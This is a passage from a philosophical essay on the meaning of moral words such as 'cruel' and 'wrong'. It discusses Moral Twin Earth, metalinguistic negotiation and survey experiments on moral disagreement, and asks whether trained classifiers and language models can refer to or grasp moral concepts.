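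| Recognitional | Understands only if others' ability counts | Understands | Understands, perhaps in part |
| Shared outlook (McDowell) | Understands only if she can imagine minding | The same, and will otherwise go wrong on new cases | Understands and fails to see |
| Externalist | Means cruelty, but understands poorly | Understands | Understands and is mistaken |
| Conceptual role | Grasps some of the role | Lacks the practical part | Understands and is mistaken |

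The accounts agree most about Calhoun. On all of them, he could understand the words and still be wrong about slavery, but on the recognitional account and Jackson and Pettit's, this depends on whether he would have changed his mind after enough honest reflection. If he would not have, the recognitional account implies that he only partly understood what he denied. Jackson and Pettit have to allow that he meant something slightly different by "wrong" from what the abolitionists meant, which is an uncomfortable conclusion because he spent years arguing with them.

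The theories disagree more about Edith. On a truth-conditional theory, she can understand "cruel" so long as she knows what it would be for an act to be cruel, but its defenders have to explain how she could know that and never be able to tell whether an act is cruel. The experiments with blind people make this less mysterious, since the participants had learned a good deal from conversation about what colours are for and how they vary. Externalists can add that Edith defers to her neighbours, but the villagers expect every adult to recognise plain cruelty, so her ignorance is more serious than Putnam's about elms. Conceptual-role theorists have to ask which part of the word's role she has grasped. If she stops doing whatever her friends tell her is cruel, Hare and Gibbard have some reason to think she grasps its practical side, although Jackson and Pettit would say she lacks nearly all the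 connections between the word and particular kinds of act.

Unlike Edith, the amoralist can tell when a moral word applies, but he lacks the moral concern that she may have. On a recognitional account like Dummett's, his indifference has no bearing on whether he understands the word. The studies of psychopathic offenders suggest that real people can come fairly close to him. Hare would say that he only reports other people's judgements, and Smith that he tries to make moral judgements and fails. Neither description fits well if he is ready to argue that the rest of us are wrong about some act, gives reasons we recognise, and turns out to be right. It would be more natural to say that he understands the word and that something is wrong with him.

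## Speakers who disagree about where a moral word applies

Hardly anyone would say that Calhoun and the abolitionists merely misunderstood each other when they argued about whether slavery was wrong, but it is harder to explain why they didn't. If what people mean by "wrong" depends on which acts they apply it to, people who apply it to very different acts mean different things. One can say "Slavery is wrong" and another "Slavery isn't wrong", and they may only seem to disagree, because both may be speaking truly. If the meaning doesn't depend on how people apply the word, they can mean the same thing and really disagree, but then something else has to make their meaning the same.

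The farmer faces this problem when an animal advocate called Nora moves to the village. She agrees with him about fathers, dentists and prisoners. But she says Hobbs was cruel to the dog, and that it is cruel to keep hens in small cages, which even the neighbours do. The farmer says neither is cruel.

### The missionary and the cannibals

Hare's *The Language of Morals* contains a famous case of this kind, in which a missionary arrives on an island of cannibals. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) retell it in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, while disowning its stereotypes of native peoples. The islanders use a word for "good" much as the missionary does, to praise people and what they do, and are surprised only by whom he praises. He calls meek and gentle people good, while they admire people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. If an islander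 says that collecting scalps is good and the missionary says it isn't, they seem to disagree about something worth arguing over.

Hare asks what would follow if the meaning of "good" depended on what people apply it to. The missionary's word would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps". Each side could then accept what the other said, because gentle people do no murder and fierce ones bring home more scalps. Since they obviously wouldn't, Hare concludes that their words mean the same and share a use in commending.

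This argument is persuasive for "good", but not for every word of praise. If the missionary's phrase book gave him a word for "gentle", and he heard the islanders use it for the men with the most scalps, he would suspect that the phrase book was wrong. "Cruel" falls between these two words. Nora and the farmer agree about so many cases that nobody would suspect a mistranslation, but the fact that they both use the word to condemn doesn't show that it applies to the same acts for both of them.

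### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar case against Boyd's theory that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. Sayre-McCord sets out their argument, which is modelled on Putnam's story about water, roughly as follows:

1. Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth. People there have words that sound like our "good" and "right", and use them as we do to recommend actions, to praise and to blame.
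2. On Earth, let us assume, the property that regulates people's use of "right" is a tendency to maximise overall pleasure.
3. On Moral Twin Earth, a different property regulates it, namely conformity to certain socially accepted rules.
4. If a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use, our "right" refers to the first property and theirs to the second.
5. So when we call a popular act of promise-breaking right and they say that it isn't right, both claims can be true. We would be like Putnam's Englishman and his duplicate, who have nothing to argue about once they learn that their rivers contain different liquids.
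6. But we would seem to be disagreeing with them. It is natural to translate their word as "right" and say that they have a different view of what is right.
7. Therefore the property that regulates people's use of a moral word does not determine what the word means or refers to.

Horgan and Timmons think that the words' role in guiding action matters more to their meaning. Like the Martians' "thgir", a word for pleasure on Moral Twin Earth would not mean "good" if pleasure did not influence people's decisions there, even if pleasure regulated our own use of "good".

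Sayre-McCord points out that communities on Earth also apply moral words by different criteria. Human suffering may regulate the farmer's use of "cruel", while the suffering of any creature that can feel regulates Nora's. Boyd could probably say that they still refer to the same thing, because they share a language and each can correct the other. But he would have more trouble saying this if they had grown up in villages that had never had contact.

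### Whether one property attracts both words

One reply is that both communities' words refer to the same property because that property attracts reference. David Lewis made the general idea, called reference magnetism, well known. For example, everything anyone has ever called green is also "green and seen before the year 2100, or blue and not seen until then". Past usage fits both descriptions, yet "green" plainly means green. Lewis explains this by saying that being green is a more natural property, meaning that the things that share it really resemble each other, and that words tend to refer to natural properties when usage fits more than one candidate.

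Mark van Roojen and others have applied this to ethics. If rightness is much more natural than the other candidate properties, both communities may be referring to it, even though at least one of them often misapplies the word. Their apparent disagreement would then be real.

The reply has some appeal in the farmer's case. "Causing needless suffering" looks like a more natural category than "causing people needless suffering", whose restriction to people seems arbitrary, so perhaps his word refers to the first. But "causing suffering" looks more natural still, and if the word referred to that, the dentist would be cruel. A defender of reference magnetism has to say how far a property's naturalness can outweigh its poor fit with people's usage. Horgan and Timmons could also stipulate that the two properties in their story are equally natural. We would still seem to disagree with the people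 of Moral Twin Earth, and naturalness could not be the reason.

Clarke-Doane objects that even if naturalness did secure shared reference, shared reference would not settle what to do. He is responding to Williamson, who suggests that one community's distinctions may be more natural than another's. Both accept that there are moral truths independent of our minds. But suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, and that a counterpart of "ought", written "ought*", applies to letting the five die. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know both facts and still have to decide whether to kill the one. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought to do would not help, since it is equally true that she ought* to do what she ought* to do.

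Naturalness doesn't help the visitor either. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word picks out a more natural property because the food they like contains a particular chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community had better taste. One could object that anyone who knows what they ought to do has already settled what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if this "settling" is just another fact, it will have a counterpart too, and if it is a commitment or an intention, then something other than knowledge of moral facts has ended the visitor's deliberation.

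This point is about deciding, and someone could accept it and still think the visitor understands "ought" perfectly. But it casts doubt on how Horgan and Timmons use their story. If we plan to kill the one and the people of Moral Twin Earth plan to stop us, we are in conflict with them whatever either side's words refer to. That conflict could be what we notice when we imagine meeting them.

### Whether the conflict shows a shared meaning

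*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the story is underdescribed and loses its force once the details are filled in. If the people of Moral Twin Earth have kept to their rules for ten thousand years, and none of them has ever thought it relevant that a rule made everyone miserable, they may seem to have an elaborate code of etiquette, and it is less tempting to translate their word as "right". But if they do change their rules when they see the misery, it is no longer clear that the rules regulate their use of the word. The article also suggests a compromise, on which moral judgements describe natural properties but the last "ought" before a person acts expresses an attitude. The two communities would then be in conflict over this final "ought", even though their moral words referred to different things.

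Horgan and Timmons have continued to defend the intuition, replying in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* to Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk it. Other philosophers deny that disagreement between communities is a special problem for naturalists. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow argue this on behalf of analytic naturalism, the view that moral claims have the same meaning as claims about the natural world.

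Sayre-McCord keeps the intuition and gives up less of Boyd's theory. On his view, which things are of the same kind depends on the best moral theory, so "right" could refer to the same thing on both planets. According to that theory, for instance, giving people pleasure and keeping to accepted rules might both be ways of respecting people. But if, according to the theory, what regulates our word has nothing in common with what regulates theirs, Sayre-McCord has to say that the words differ in meaning.

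### Arguing over how to use the word

Plunkett and Sundell reject the inference from disagreement to shared meaning, which Hare, Horgan and Timmons all rely on. They think people often disagree while meaning different things by the same word, because their dispute is a "metalinguistic negotiation". Each person uses the word in a way that promotes a view about how people should use it, usually without mentioning the word or realising that the dispute is about its use.

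In one of their examples, Anne accepts the United Nations definition of "torture" and says that waterboarding is torture. Ben accepts the narrower definition that the Bush administration favoured and says that it isn't. Each may be right by their own definition. But they still disagree about which definition to use, and this matters because people use the word "torture" in deciding how to treat prisoners and whom to hold responsible.

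Nora and the farmer could be arguing over how to use the word "cruel". She means "causing needless suffering", he means "causing people needless suffering", and both say something true about Hobbs. But once the village calls a man cruel, nobody will sell him a dog or send a son to work for him. By calling Hobbs cruel, Nora is pressing the village to extend this treatment to people who beat dogs, and by refusing to call him cruel, the farmer is resisting her. This explains why they would keep arguing after defining their terms.

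Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh, in *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, object that if each speaker's own way of applying a word fixed what he meant by it, moral truth would be too easy to achieve. On this view, if Ben defined torture as giving sweets to prisoners, he would be speaking truly when he said that waterboarding isn't torture. Ben wouldn't accept this. Like most people, he thinks he could be wrong about what torture is, and that learning what waterboarding is like might correct him.

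They also argue that the same problem arises if Anne and Ben are negotiating over how to define "torture". The two can disagree about which definition best serves the word's purpose only if they have the same purpose in mind. They probably differ about that as well, for example about whether collective security is relevant. Björkholm (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*, raises a similar worry about circularity. If two people mean different things by "wrong", they may also mean different things by "ought" when they argue about how they ought to use "wrong". She adds, following Herman Cappelen, that the negotiation account gets the topic wrong, since people who argue about abortion are arguing about abortion and not about a word.

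The objection about topic is perhaps the least damaging, because Plunkett and Sundell already allow that speakers may not know what their dispute is about. It is harder to explain why anyone would continue a negotiation after recognising it as one. Schroeter and colleagues describe American senators who argued over whether care for the elderly was "infrastructure", when the real issue was whether to pay for it. If the senators had been more honest, they would have dropped the word and debated the spending. Schroeter and colleagues accept that some disputes are negotiations, and Plunkett and Sundell do not insist on this analysis for any particular area of moral language. The analysis fits Plunkett and Sundell's example of whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, where little depends on the answer and nobody expects a hidden fact.

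### Sharing a word without sharing criteria

The rival proposal is that people can mean the same thing by a word without having the same criteria for applying it, because of how their uses of the word are connected. Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh (2020), in *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, illustrate this with a conversation about the composer Ruth Crawford Seeger. One person says that she was the most important American composer of the twentieth century, a second denies it, and a third asks who she is. The three don't share a description of her, and the third knows only that the others have just mentioned her. They are still all talking about the same woman, because each speaker takes up the name from the one before.

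Schroeter and colleagues call this the relational model, and they contrast it with a matching model, on which people share a topic only if they understand it the same way. They apply the relational model to two lawyers who disagree about what defamation is. A newspaper reports that a businessman has been helping the police investigate a mafia boss, and he sues. The newspaper's lawyer says that a report is defamatory only if it lowers someone's reputation among right-thinking people, who approve of helping the police. The businessman's lawyer says that the relevant harm is to his reputation among the people he lives with, who despise informers. The lawyers have different theories, but both are continuing a single legal practice, and Schroeter and colleagues think that "defamation" refers to whatever would best serve the core purposes of that practice.

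On this account, we can presume that the farmer means what Nora means, because when he answers "No, it wasn't", he is taking up the word she has just used. But he may mean something different if he cares more about his own understanding of the word than about meaning the same as other speakers.

The relational account explains ordinary moral arguments better than negotiation does, because it allows that both people could be wrong. But it explains less about Moral Twin Earth, where nobody has taken up a word from us. Perhaps we begin to share a topic with the people there only when we start talking to them, which Horgan and Timmons would presumably find too late. People can also disagree about the purposes of a practice. Nora may think that we call things cruel to protect whatever can suffer, while the farmer may think that we do it to help people live together. If nothing settles which of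 them is right, it is not clear what would make the word apply to the dog.

### A question both sides accept

Björkholm tries to explain moral disagreement on behalf of contextualists, who think what "wrong" applies to varies with the moral standards of the speaker or her society. "Tall" varies in a similar way. If one person says Jim is tall, meaning tall for a boy of twelve, and another denies it, meaning tall for a grown man, they will stop arguing as soon as they find out what the other meant. But a conservative and a progressive won't stop arguing about abortion when they find out they have different standards.

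Björkholm thinks the difference is in the questions that people have agreed to try to settle. In the argument about Jim, each person wrongly assumes that the other is answering the same question. The conservative and the progressive do share a question, but Björkholm calls it opaque. "Did Ukraine win Eurovision?" has one possible answer under "yes" and one under "no", whereas "Is abortion wrong?" has several under each, because "wrong" works as a placeholder. The "yes" answers are that abortion has property F, that it has property G, and so on, where each property makes an act wrong according to a different standard. The "no" answers deny these claims. Both speakers offer an answer, and both answers may be true, but neither speaker accepts the other's answer as settling the question. They keep trying to settle it because it bears on the larger question of what to do, which they also want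 to settle.

In the village, Nora and the farmer disagree about whether Hobbs was cruel. Nora says he was because he caused needless suffering, while the farmer disagrees because no person suffered. They can accept each other's facts and still have a question to settle, since both have to live with Hobbs and his dog. Their disagreement is then about Hobbs, as it seems it should be, rather than about the word "cruel".

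It is less clear what determines which answers belong under the question. If a third villager said that an act is cruel when it happens on a Tuesday, that would hardly count as another possible answer. Presumably an answer has to mention something people could use in deciding whom to blame or stop, but then the word's practical role largely determines which answers count. The farmer may also not accept the question, if the word seems as out of place to him here as it does when applied to the weather. Many people also think that such a question has one correct answer. If contextualism is true, Björkholm has to say that they are mistaken about which question they are asking.

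### What people say about distant disagreements

All these arguments appeal to what seems to be a disagreement. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe tested whether people think a moral disagreement requires somebody to be mistaken. They adapted a method from Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), who had found that people are less inclined to say one side must be wrong when the two sides are more foreign to each other.

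In the first experiment, 248 people recruited online read about Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong. Jim overhears and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." For some participants Sam was a fellow student, and for others the person Jim contradicted was a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial. Each participant rated a single statement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement). The statement was either that at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect, or that it was appropriate for Jim to say "No". A second experiment, with 521 people, left out Jim's "No" and replaced the statement about it with the statement that the two speakers disagree. The average ratings were:

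| Whom Jim contradicts | "No" is appropriate (first experiment) | One must be incorrect (first experiment) | They disagree (second experiment) | One must be incorrect (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow student | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Member of an Amazonian tribe | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

People thought that Jim disagreed with the extraterrestrial almost as much as with the student, but they were much less sure that one of them had to be wrong. A third experiment, with 299 people, repeated the extraterrestrial case from the first and got nearly the same result, with averages of 5.1 for the "No" and 3.7 for incorrectness. It also included a factual dispute, in which an extraterrestrial says that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter. The averages for that dispute were 5.6 and 5.2, and the difference was not statistically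 significant.

Khoo and Knobe conclude that two people can disagree morally without either saying anything false. They compare such a disagreement to one person saying "Let's get a coffee" and another replying "No, let's get a beer". On their view, Jim and the extraterrestrial are making incompatible proposals about which norms to accept in the conversation.

The experiments don't quite show that people think both speakers could be right. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so nobody said both that the speakers disagreed and that neither had to be mistaken. The incorrectness ratings in the extraterrestrial case were close to 4, the middle of the scale, and varied widely, so the participants seem to have been divided. The evidence that the gap between the two ratings grows with cultural distance was also just short of statistical significance in the second experiment,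 and weaker in the first.

Moss (2025) reports that people see moral relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, so participants who said that both speakers could be correct may have been trying to seem tolerant rather than answering based on what "wrong" means. But *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) reports that most participants in its survey denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. The survey used a new design rather than repeating Khoo and Knobe's experiments, but its result makes it more believable that some people meant what they said about the extraterrestrial. Hopster notes that critics doubt whether surveys can reveal what people would think after reflection, which is what many philosophers want to know.

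### Which accounts the experiments favour

The results count most clearly against the argument from Moral Twin Earth. If people can see a disagreement without being confident that anyone is mistaken, then the fact that we seem to disagree with the people of Moral Twin Earth is weak evidence that our moral words and theirs have the same reference. This helps Boyd only by weakening an objection to him. The support is also modest, because the same two researchers ran all three experiments, and the moral cases were all about the same stabbing.

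The results fit Björkholm's account and Plunkett and Sundell's fairly well, because both allow people to disagree even when all their claims are true. The results fit Hare's and Gibbard's views only in part. Those views predict that people will see a conflict however foreign the other speaker is, but they give no obvious reason to expect people to become less sure that somebody is mistaken as the speaker becomes more foreign. A truth-conditional theorist who thinks one moral standard binds everyone has to say that many participants were wrong about the extraterrestrial. They could have been, because a person can understand "wrong" and still have false beliefs about how far moral standards reach. Khoo and Knobe say their argument doesn't require the participants' answers to be true.

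The results were different when the speakers shared a culture. The incorrectness ratings were 5.1 and 5.4, about the same as the 5.2 for Napoleon's helicopter, so people seem to have treated a moral dispute between fellow students much like a factual one. Nora and the farmer are more like the students than like Jim and the extraterrestrial. Most people would probably say that one of them is mistaken about the dog, which fits the presumption of shared meaning better than the idea that each is speaking truly in a private sense.

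## What the rival accounts imply for a trained system

Someone could easily give a machine the farmer's blind spot without meaning to. A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, and its makers usually train it on examples that people have already labelled. Suppose the village schoolteacher trains one to read a short description of an act and output "cruel" or "not cruel". She labels ten cases:

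- Cruel: a father mocks his son's stammer; some boys stone a beggar; a guard starves his prisoners; a warder tells a prisoner, falsely, that his pardon has come; Agnes burns her sister's letters.
- Not cruel: a dentist drills a tooth; a nurse peels a dressing off a burn; a mother combs the knots out of her daughter's hair; a coach makes a tired runner finish her laps; a vet stitches a dog's paw.

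The teacher happened not to think of cruelty to animals, so every victim in the first list is a person. After training, the classifier gets all ten cases right, but at least two rules would produce these results. On the wide rule, an act is cruel if it causes needless suffering. On the narrow rule, it is cruel only if it causes a person needless suffering.

| Case | Teacher's label | Wide rule | Narrow rule |
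|---|---|---|---|
| The five acts in the first list | Cruel | Cruel | Cruel |
| The five acts in the second list | Not cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| Hobbs beats a tethered dog for amusement | None | Cruel | Not cruel |
| A man keeps a parrot alone in a dark shed | None | Cruel | Not cruel |

The ten verdicts don't show which rule the classifier follows. The vet's case doesn't help, because the dog needs its stitches and stitching it isn't cruel under either rule. We could learn more by giving the classifier the case of Hobbs. If it outputs "not cruel", it follows something closer to the narrow rule. But as with the farmer, we could then say either that the classifier has the concept of cruelty and has misapplied it, or that it has a narrower concept and has applied it correctly. Testing it on more animals won't settle this, because both descriptions predict the same verdicts.

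### What each position would add

On the truth-conditional account, we have to choose between two axioms for the output "cruel". Davidson's interpreter would look at what else the speaker says. The farmer talks about dogs and pain, and we can ask him whether the beating would be cruel if dogs mattered as much as children. The classifier has only two possible outputs and can't combine them into anything longer, so there is nothing else to interpret. A Davidsonian should probably say that neither axiom is correct, because the outputs aren't sentences of a language.

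Someone who holds the recognitional account would give the classifier the story of the woman and the child on the beach one fact at a time. Its verdict should change from "cruel" to "not cruel" and back as the facts are added. If the classifier managed this for people but never for animals, it would understand "cruel" in part, like the farmer. However, it would be recognising cruelty only in descriptions, after somebody else had looked at the child and decided which facts to write down.

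McDowell would ask what makes the five cruel acts alike for the classifier. It has no concern for anyone's suffering, so it is in Ida's position. If cruel acts are shapeless, meaning that they share no pattern that can be described in non-evaluative terms, he would expect it to eventually make mistakes about people as well as dogs.

Externalists would look at the teacher. She speaks English, and if her neighbours are right about the dog, her word "cruel" applies to what Hobbs did. If the classifier's output means the same as her word, its verdict about the dog is a mistake, and she can correct it by retraining. But the output is only weakly connected to her word. She could have labelled the cases 1 and 0, and the classifier would have learnt the same thing. It would then be odd to insist that its "1" means "cruel", except in the sense that she reads it that way.

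On conceptual-role accounts, understanding a moral word depends on what follows from the verdict, and in the classifier nothing does. It doesn't infer that the father should stop, and it has no plans that the verdict could change. If the parish council fined everyone whose act the classifier labelled "cruel", the output would affect what people do, but only because of the council's plans. The classifier would be rather like the Martians who apply "thgir" to all the right acts but take no practical interest in them. Hare and Gibbard would say it has neither the wide concept nor the narrow one.

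So only the externalist gives us much reason to call the classifier *mistaken* about the dog, and even that reason is doubtful for such a simple program.

In "Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases" (2006), Marcello Guarini explored the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that moral learning needs no principles. He trained small neural networks to sort brief descriptions of killing and letting die into acceptable and unacceptable. He concluded that some sorting may be possible without the explicit use of principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify a case they have already judged, as the neighbours want the farmer to do with the dog.

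### Whether a language model's words refer to anything

Large language models learn to predict the next piece of text from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about cruelty to animals. Such a model can produce reasons as well as verdicts, so it escapes some of the classifier's limitations. But this training provides only text, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody could learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined a very clever octopus that listens in on two people's messages and learns to imitate them. The octopus might use "coconut" just as the two people do, but Bender and Koller think it would not know what the word means, because it has never been on land.

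Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024) that Bender and Koller ask too much. In their example, Luke reads in a one-sentence article that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has never heard of Peano, and the sentence is false because the proof was Gödel's. But when Luke repeats it, he still refers to Peano and says something false about him, because his use of the name goes back, through the article and other people's writings, to Peano himself. The text that goes into a language model has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that this may be enough for the model's words to refer, whatever beliefs or experience the model lacks.

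In 2025, Ostertag replied in *Language Models and Externalism* that history doesn't explain as much as this. He relies on the idea that an explanation accounts for why one thing is so *rather than* another. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. If John has paresis and José doesn't, John's untreated syphilis explains the difference if José never had untreated syphilis, but not if he did.

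The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since there has never been any XYZ on Earth. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Whenever people came across water they also came across oxygen, so both are equally part of the word's history. People's deference to chemists may not settle the matter, because chemists don't always reserve the word for pure samples of H2O, even at work. Ostertag doubts that we can say which of their uses count without mentioning anyone's beliefs or ability to tell things apart, both of which Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to leave out.

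The teacher's classifier has the same problem. Every cruel act in its training had human victims, so its history fits the concepts of cruelty and cruelty to people equally well. The teacher may also have met only human victims when she learnt the word "cruel", but she could intend to use it as her parents did. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had intentions of this kind, or if reference turned out not to require them, but he doubts both.

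### Koch and Green

The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work underlies much of this debate, thought that a speaker takes over a name's reference only if he intends to use the name as the people he heard it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no intentions, and tries to show that they can refer without them. He thinks Kripke's requirement is meant to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name. People ensure it by intending to speak as others do. Training ensures it for a language model, because engineers build the model to use words just as they occur in the training text, so it can't decide to call an aardvark Napoleon. Koch adds that someone who has learnt a name doesn't need a fresh intention every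 time she uses it. She keeps the old reference unless she forms an intention to change it, and a system with no intentions meets that condition automatically.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, is not persuaded that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learn from. One writer may have been looking at a red beach ball when she called it red, and another may have been apologising. A model that has only text can't see a ball, and Koch doesn't claim that it can apologise. Green's point seems right, but it may not weaken Koch's position much, because a blind woman who calls the ball red still refers to the colour without seeing it.

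Green thinks there is an easier way to the same conclusion. He can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, so long as he treats it as a sentence, with a noun followed by a verb. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this a phatic act. The words keep their usual meaning, so Green has uttered a sentence that means that the dog barks, and it may be true. By contrast, dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would not form words. Green argues that language models perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar, and that their words therefore have their ordinary meanings.

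### Hattiangadi and Schoubye on missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of this. They start from ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say her statement was false, although her listeners would naturally have taken her to mean the cricket bat. So what she said depends on what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else, and a speaker has to connect it with one set of conventions rather than another. They think language models can't have the necessary intentions, so nothing makes a model's outputs mean one thing rather than another.

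The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are simple enough for a child to have. It is enough that a concept, such as the concept of the animal, explains why the speaker produced the word "bat". According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has nothing that could play this role, because it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the sentence is about animals or cricket. That is true only of the first stage of processing. A modern language model then repeatedly adjusts those numbers using the surrounding words, so its later states differ between the two uses. A difference in internal states isn't enough to make them intentions, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye need another reason to say that such a state couldn't be one.

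Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument, which does not depend on how a model represents words. If a community whose language had the same grammar as English but very different meanings had produced exactly the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on them would end up in exactly the same state. They take this to show that the model's outputs depend on the statistics of the text and not on whether it makes sense. This needn't trouble an externalist, because Putnam's Englishman and his duplicate on Twin Earth were also in the same state, yet by "water" one meant H2O and the other meant XYZ.

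Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that we read meaning into a language model's outputs, much as we would if an ant crawling over sand happened to leave a trail that looked like a sentence. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn a great deal from it. The comparison is too strong, though, because the ant's trail looks like English by accident, while a language model produces English because people wrote the text it was trained on.

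### What changes for moral words

Most of these examples are names, liquids and animals. Koch extends his argument to words such as "money" and "woman" because he thinks they too pick out objective types, which people can name in the way Putnam described for "water". He doesn't discuss moral words. Boyd would add "good" to the list, and Sayre-McCord could add it if the best moral theory supplied the type. Someone who doubts that cruel acts form an objective type will not think a model can inherit reference to one.

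Green's argument doesn't depend on this. He means it to cover every kind of meaningful expression, including words like "not" and "every", so presumably it covers "wrong" too. On his view, if a language model produces "Beating a dog for amusement is cruel", the sentence means the same as it would if Nora said it. But this tells us very little about the model, because Green could utter the Swahili sentence without understanding it. He deliberately leaves open whether a machine can understand a language.

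The need for intentions may be greater with moral words. "Cruel" has more than one use, as in "cruel winter", and if contextualists are right, what "wrong" applies to also depends on whose moral standards are in question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about "tall", which has no definite meaning unless the speaker has a comparison in mind. If "wrong" works like this, we would have to ask by whose standards a model calls something wrong. The conversation will often supply an answer, since a model usually takes up a word the user has just typed, but when it doesn't, there may be none.

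Hare and Gibbard explain what "wrong" means by the prescriptions or plans it expresses, which raises a different difficulty. Even if a model's sentence has its ordinary meaning, the model may have no plan for it to express. An actor who shouts "You have done wrong!" on stage isn't planning to blame anyone, though his words have their usual meaning. A model that controls other software is harder to classify. If it outputs that a request would be cruel and then doesn't carry out the request, the word seems to have some connection with what the model does.

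Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard, by which an artificial system would have an ethics of its own only if it could work out for itself which moral principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them on reflection. According to Lu, present language models don't meet the first condition, because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word and can't derive principles. But Lu also says that we should judge a system by what it can do and not by the process it uses. If so, we can't rule a model out because it works by prediction, and would have to find out, partly by experiment, whether it can derive principles.

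Another difficulty comes from the training text. With the classifier, we couldn't tell cruelty from cruelty to people. Several examples of cruelty to animals would fix that, and a language model's training text contains thousands. But another pair of rules fits almost any text equally well:

1. Apply "cruel" to acts that are cruel.
2. Apply "cruel" to acts that people call cruel.

The two rules give the same answers wherever people are right, but different answers where nearly everyone who wrote about a practice overlooked its cruelty. In those cases the second rule predicts the text better, so training a model to predict text seems to favour that rule. Later training on people's ratings won't remove the problem if the raters have the same blind spot. On an externalist account, a model that followed the second rule could still *mean* cruelty by "cruel", as the villagers could if none of them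 recognised cruelty to animals, but it would repeat the mistakes of the people it learned from.

A model may still be able to do better than its training text. Just as the girl came to see that her uncle's silences were cruel, a model might find that what people say about one practice applies to another they have overlooked. People often condemn in general terms what they excuse in particular cases, so the text may contain what a model needs to correct some of the judgments in it.

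### Morality "in concept"

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, think a language model has a good grasp of morality before anyone tries to give it values. They treat meaning as a relation in which one thing an agent encounters picks out another, as a loud noise picks out a threat for an animal. Anything with such relations can mean things, whether or not it has a mind. In a language model, the text so far picks out the next piece of text, and training adjusts these relations.

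On this theory, a value such as fairness is a social object made up of everything a society has connected with fairness over its history, including disagreements about it. Pock and colleagues think that the whole body of human writing is a good model of a society's meanings, and that a language model approximates this body of writing and therefore grasps fairness "in concept". Giving a model values "in content" means building in a particular view of what is fair. They think much of present training does this, removing most of what the model has absorbed and leaving the values of the people who trained it. If a model outputs that helping a friend spread fake news is fine, we should at least consider whether it has picked up a moral outlook that some people hold.

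Pock and colleagues add the important condition that the model must represent society faithfully, and they admit that models often don't. For example, peoples with a strong oral tradition leave little text, so they may hardly appear in a model's training data. Pock and colleagues also accept that society is unjust in ways a faithful model would reproduce, and that some training in particular values is necessary.

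The claim made by Pock and colleagues is closest to Jackson and Pettit's account, since both explain moral concepts by a network of connections. But Jackson and Pettit include connections with how people behave, and let the network's meaning depend on what people would accept after reflection. The network that Pock and colleagues describe contains Calhoun's speeches as well as the abolitionists' replies, and nothing in it shows who was right. Pock and colleagues also set aside the question of what words refer to. This makes it easy for a model to grasp a concept, but it removes the distinction we needed for the classifier. If there is nothing for "cruel" to be true of apart from the connections people have made, no one can ask whether the whole society has been misapplying it.

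A model that grasped morality in this way would resemble Williams's observer, or many such observers combined. It could predict what a utilitarian, a bishop or the farmer would call cruel, which is probably more than most villagers could do. But we still wouldn't know which of these people, if any, the model agrees with when it calls something cruel in its own voice.

### Concepts that nobody has

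So far we have assumed that the classifier's concept must be either cruelty or cruelty to people. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever warn against this kind of assumption in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They are externalists, but they think that existing theories of reference include features specific to humans, and that we should remove these before applying the theories to machines. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the resulting view is that a system can denote whatever is the dominant source of the information it received in training, even if it has no intentions. Cappelen and Dever also take seriously the possibility that an artificial system's contents are alien, so that no human word expresses them.

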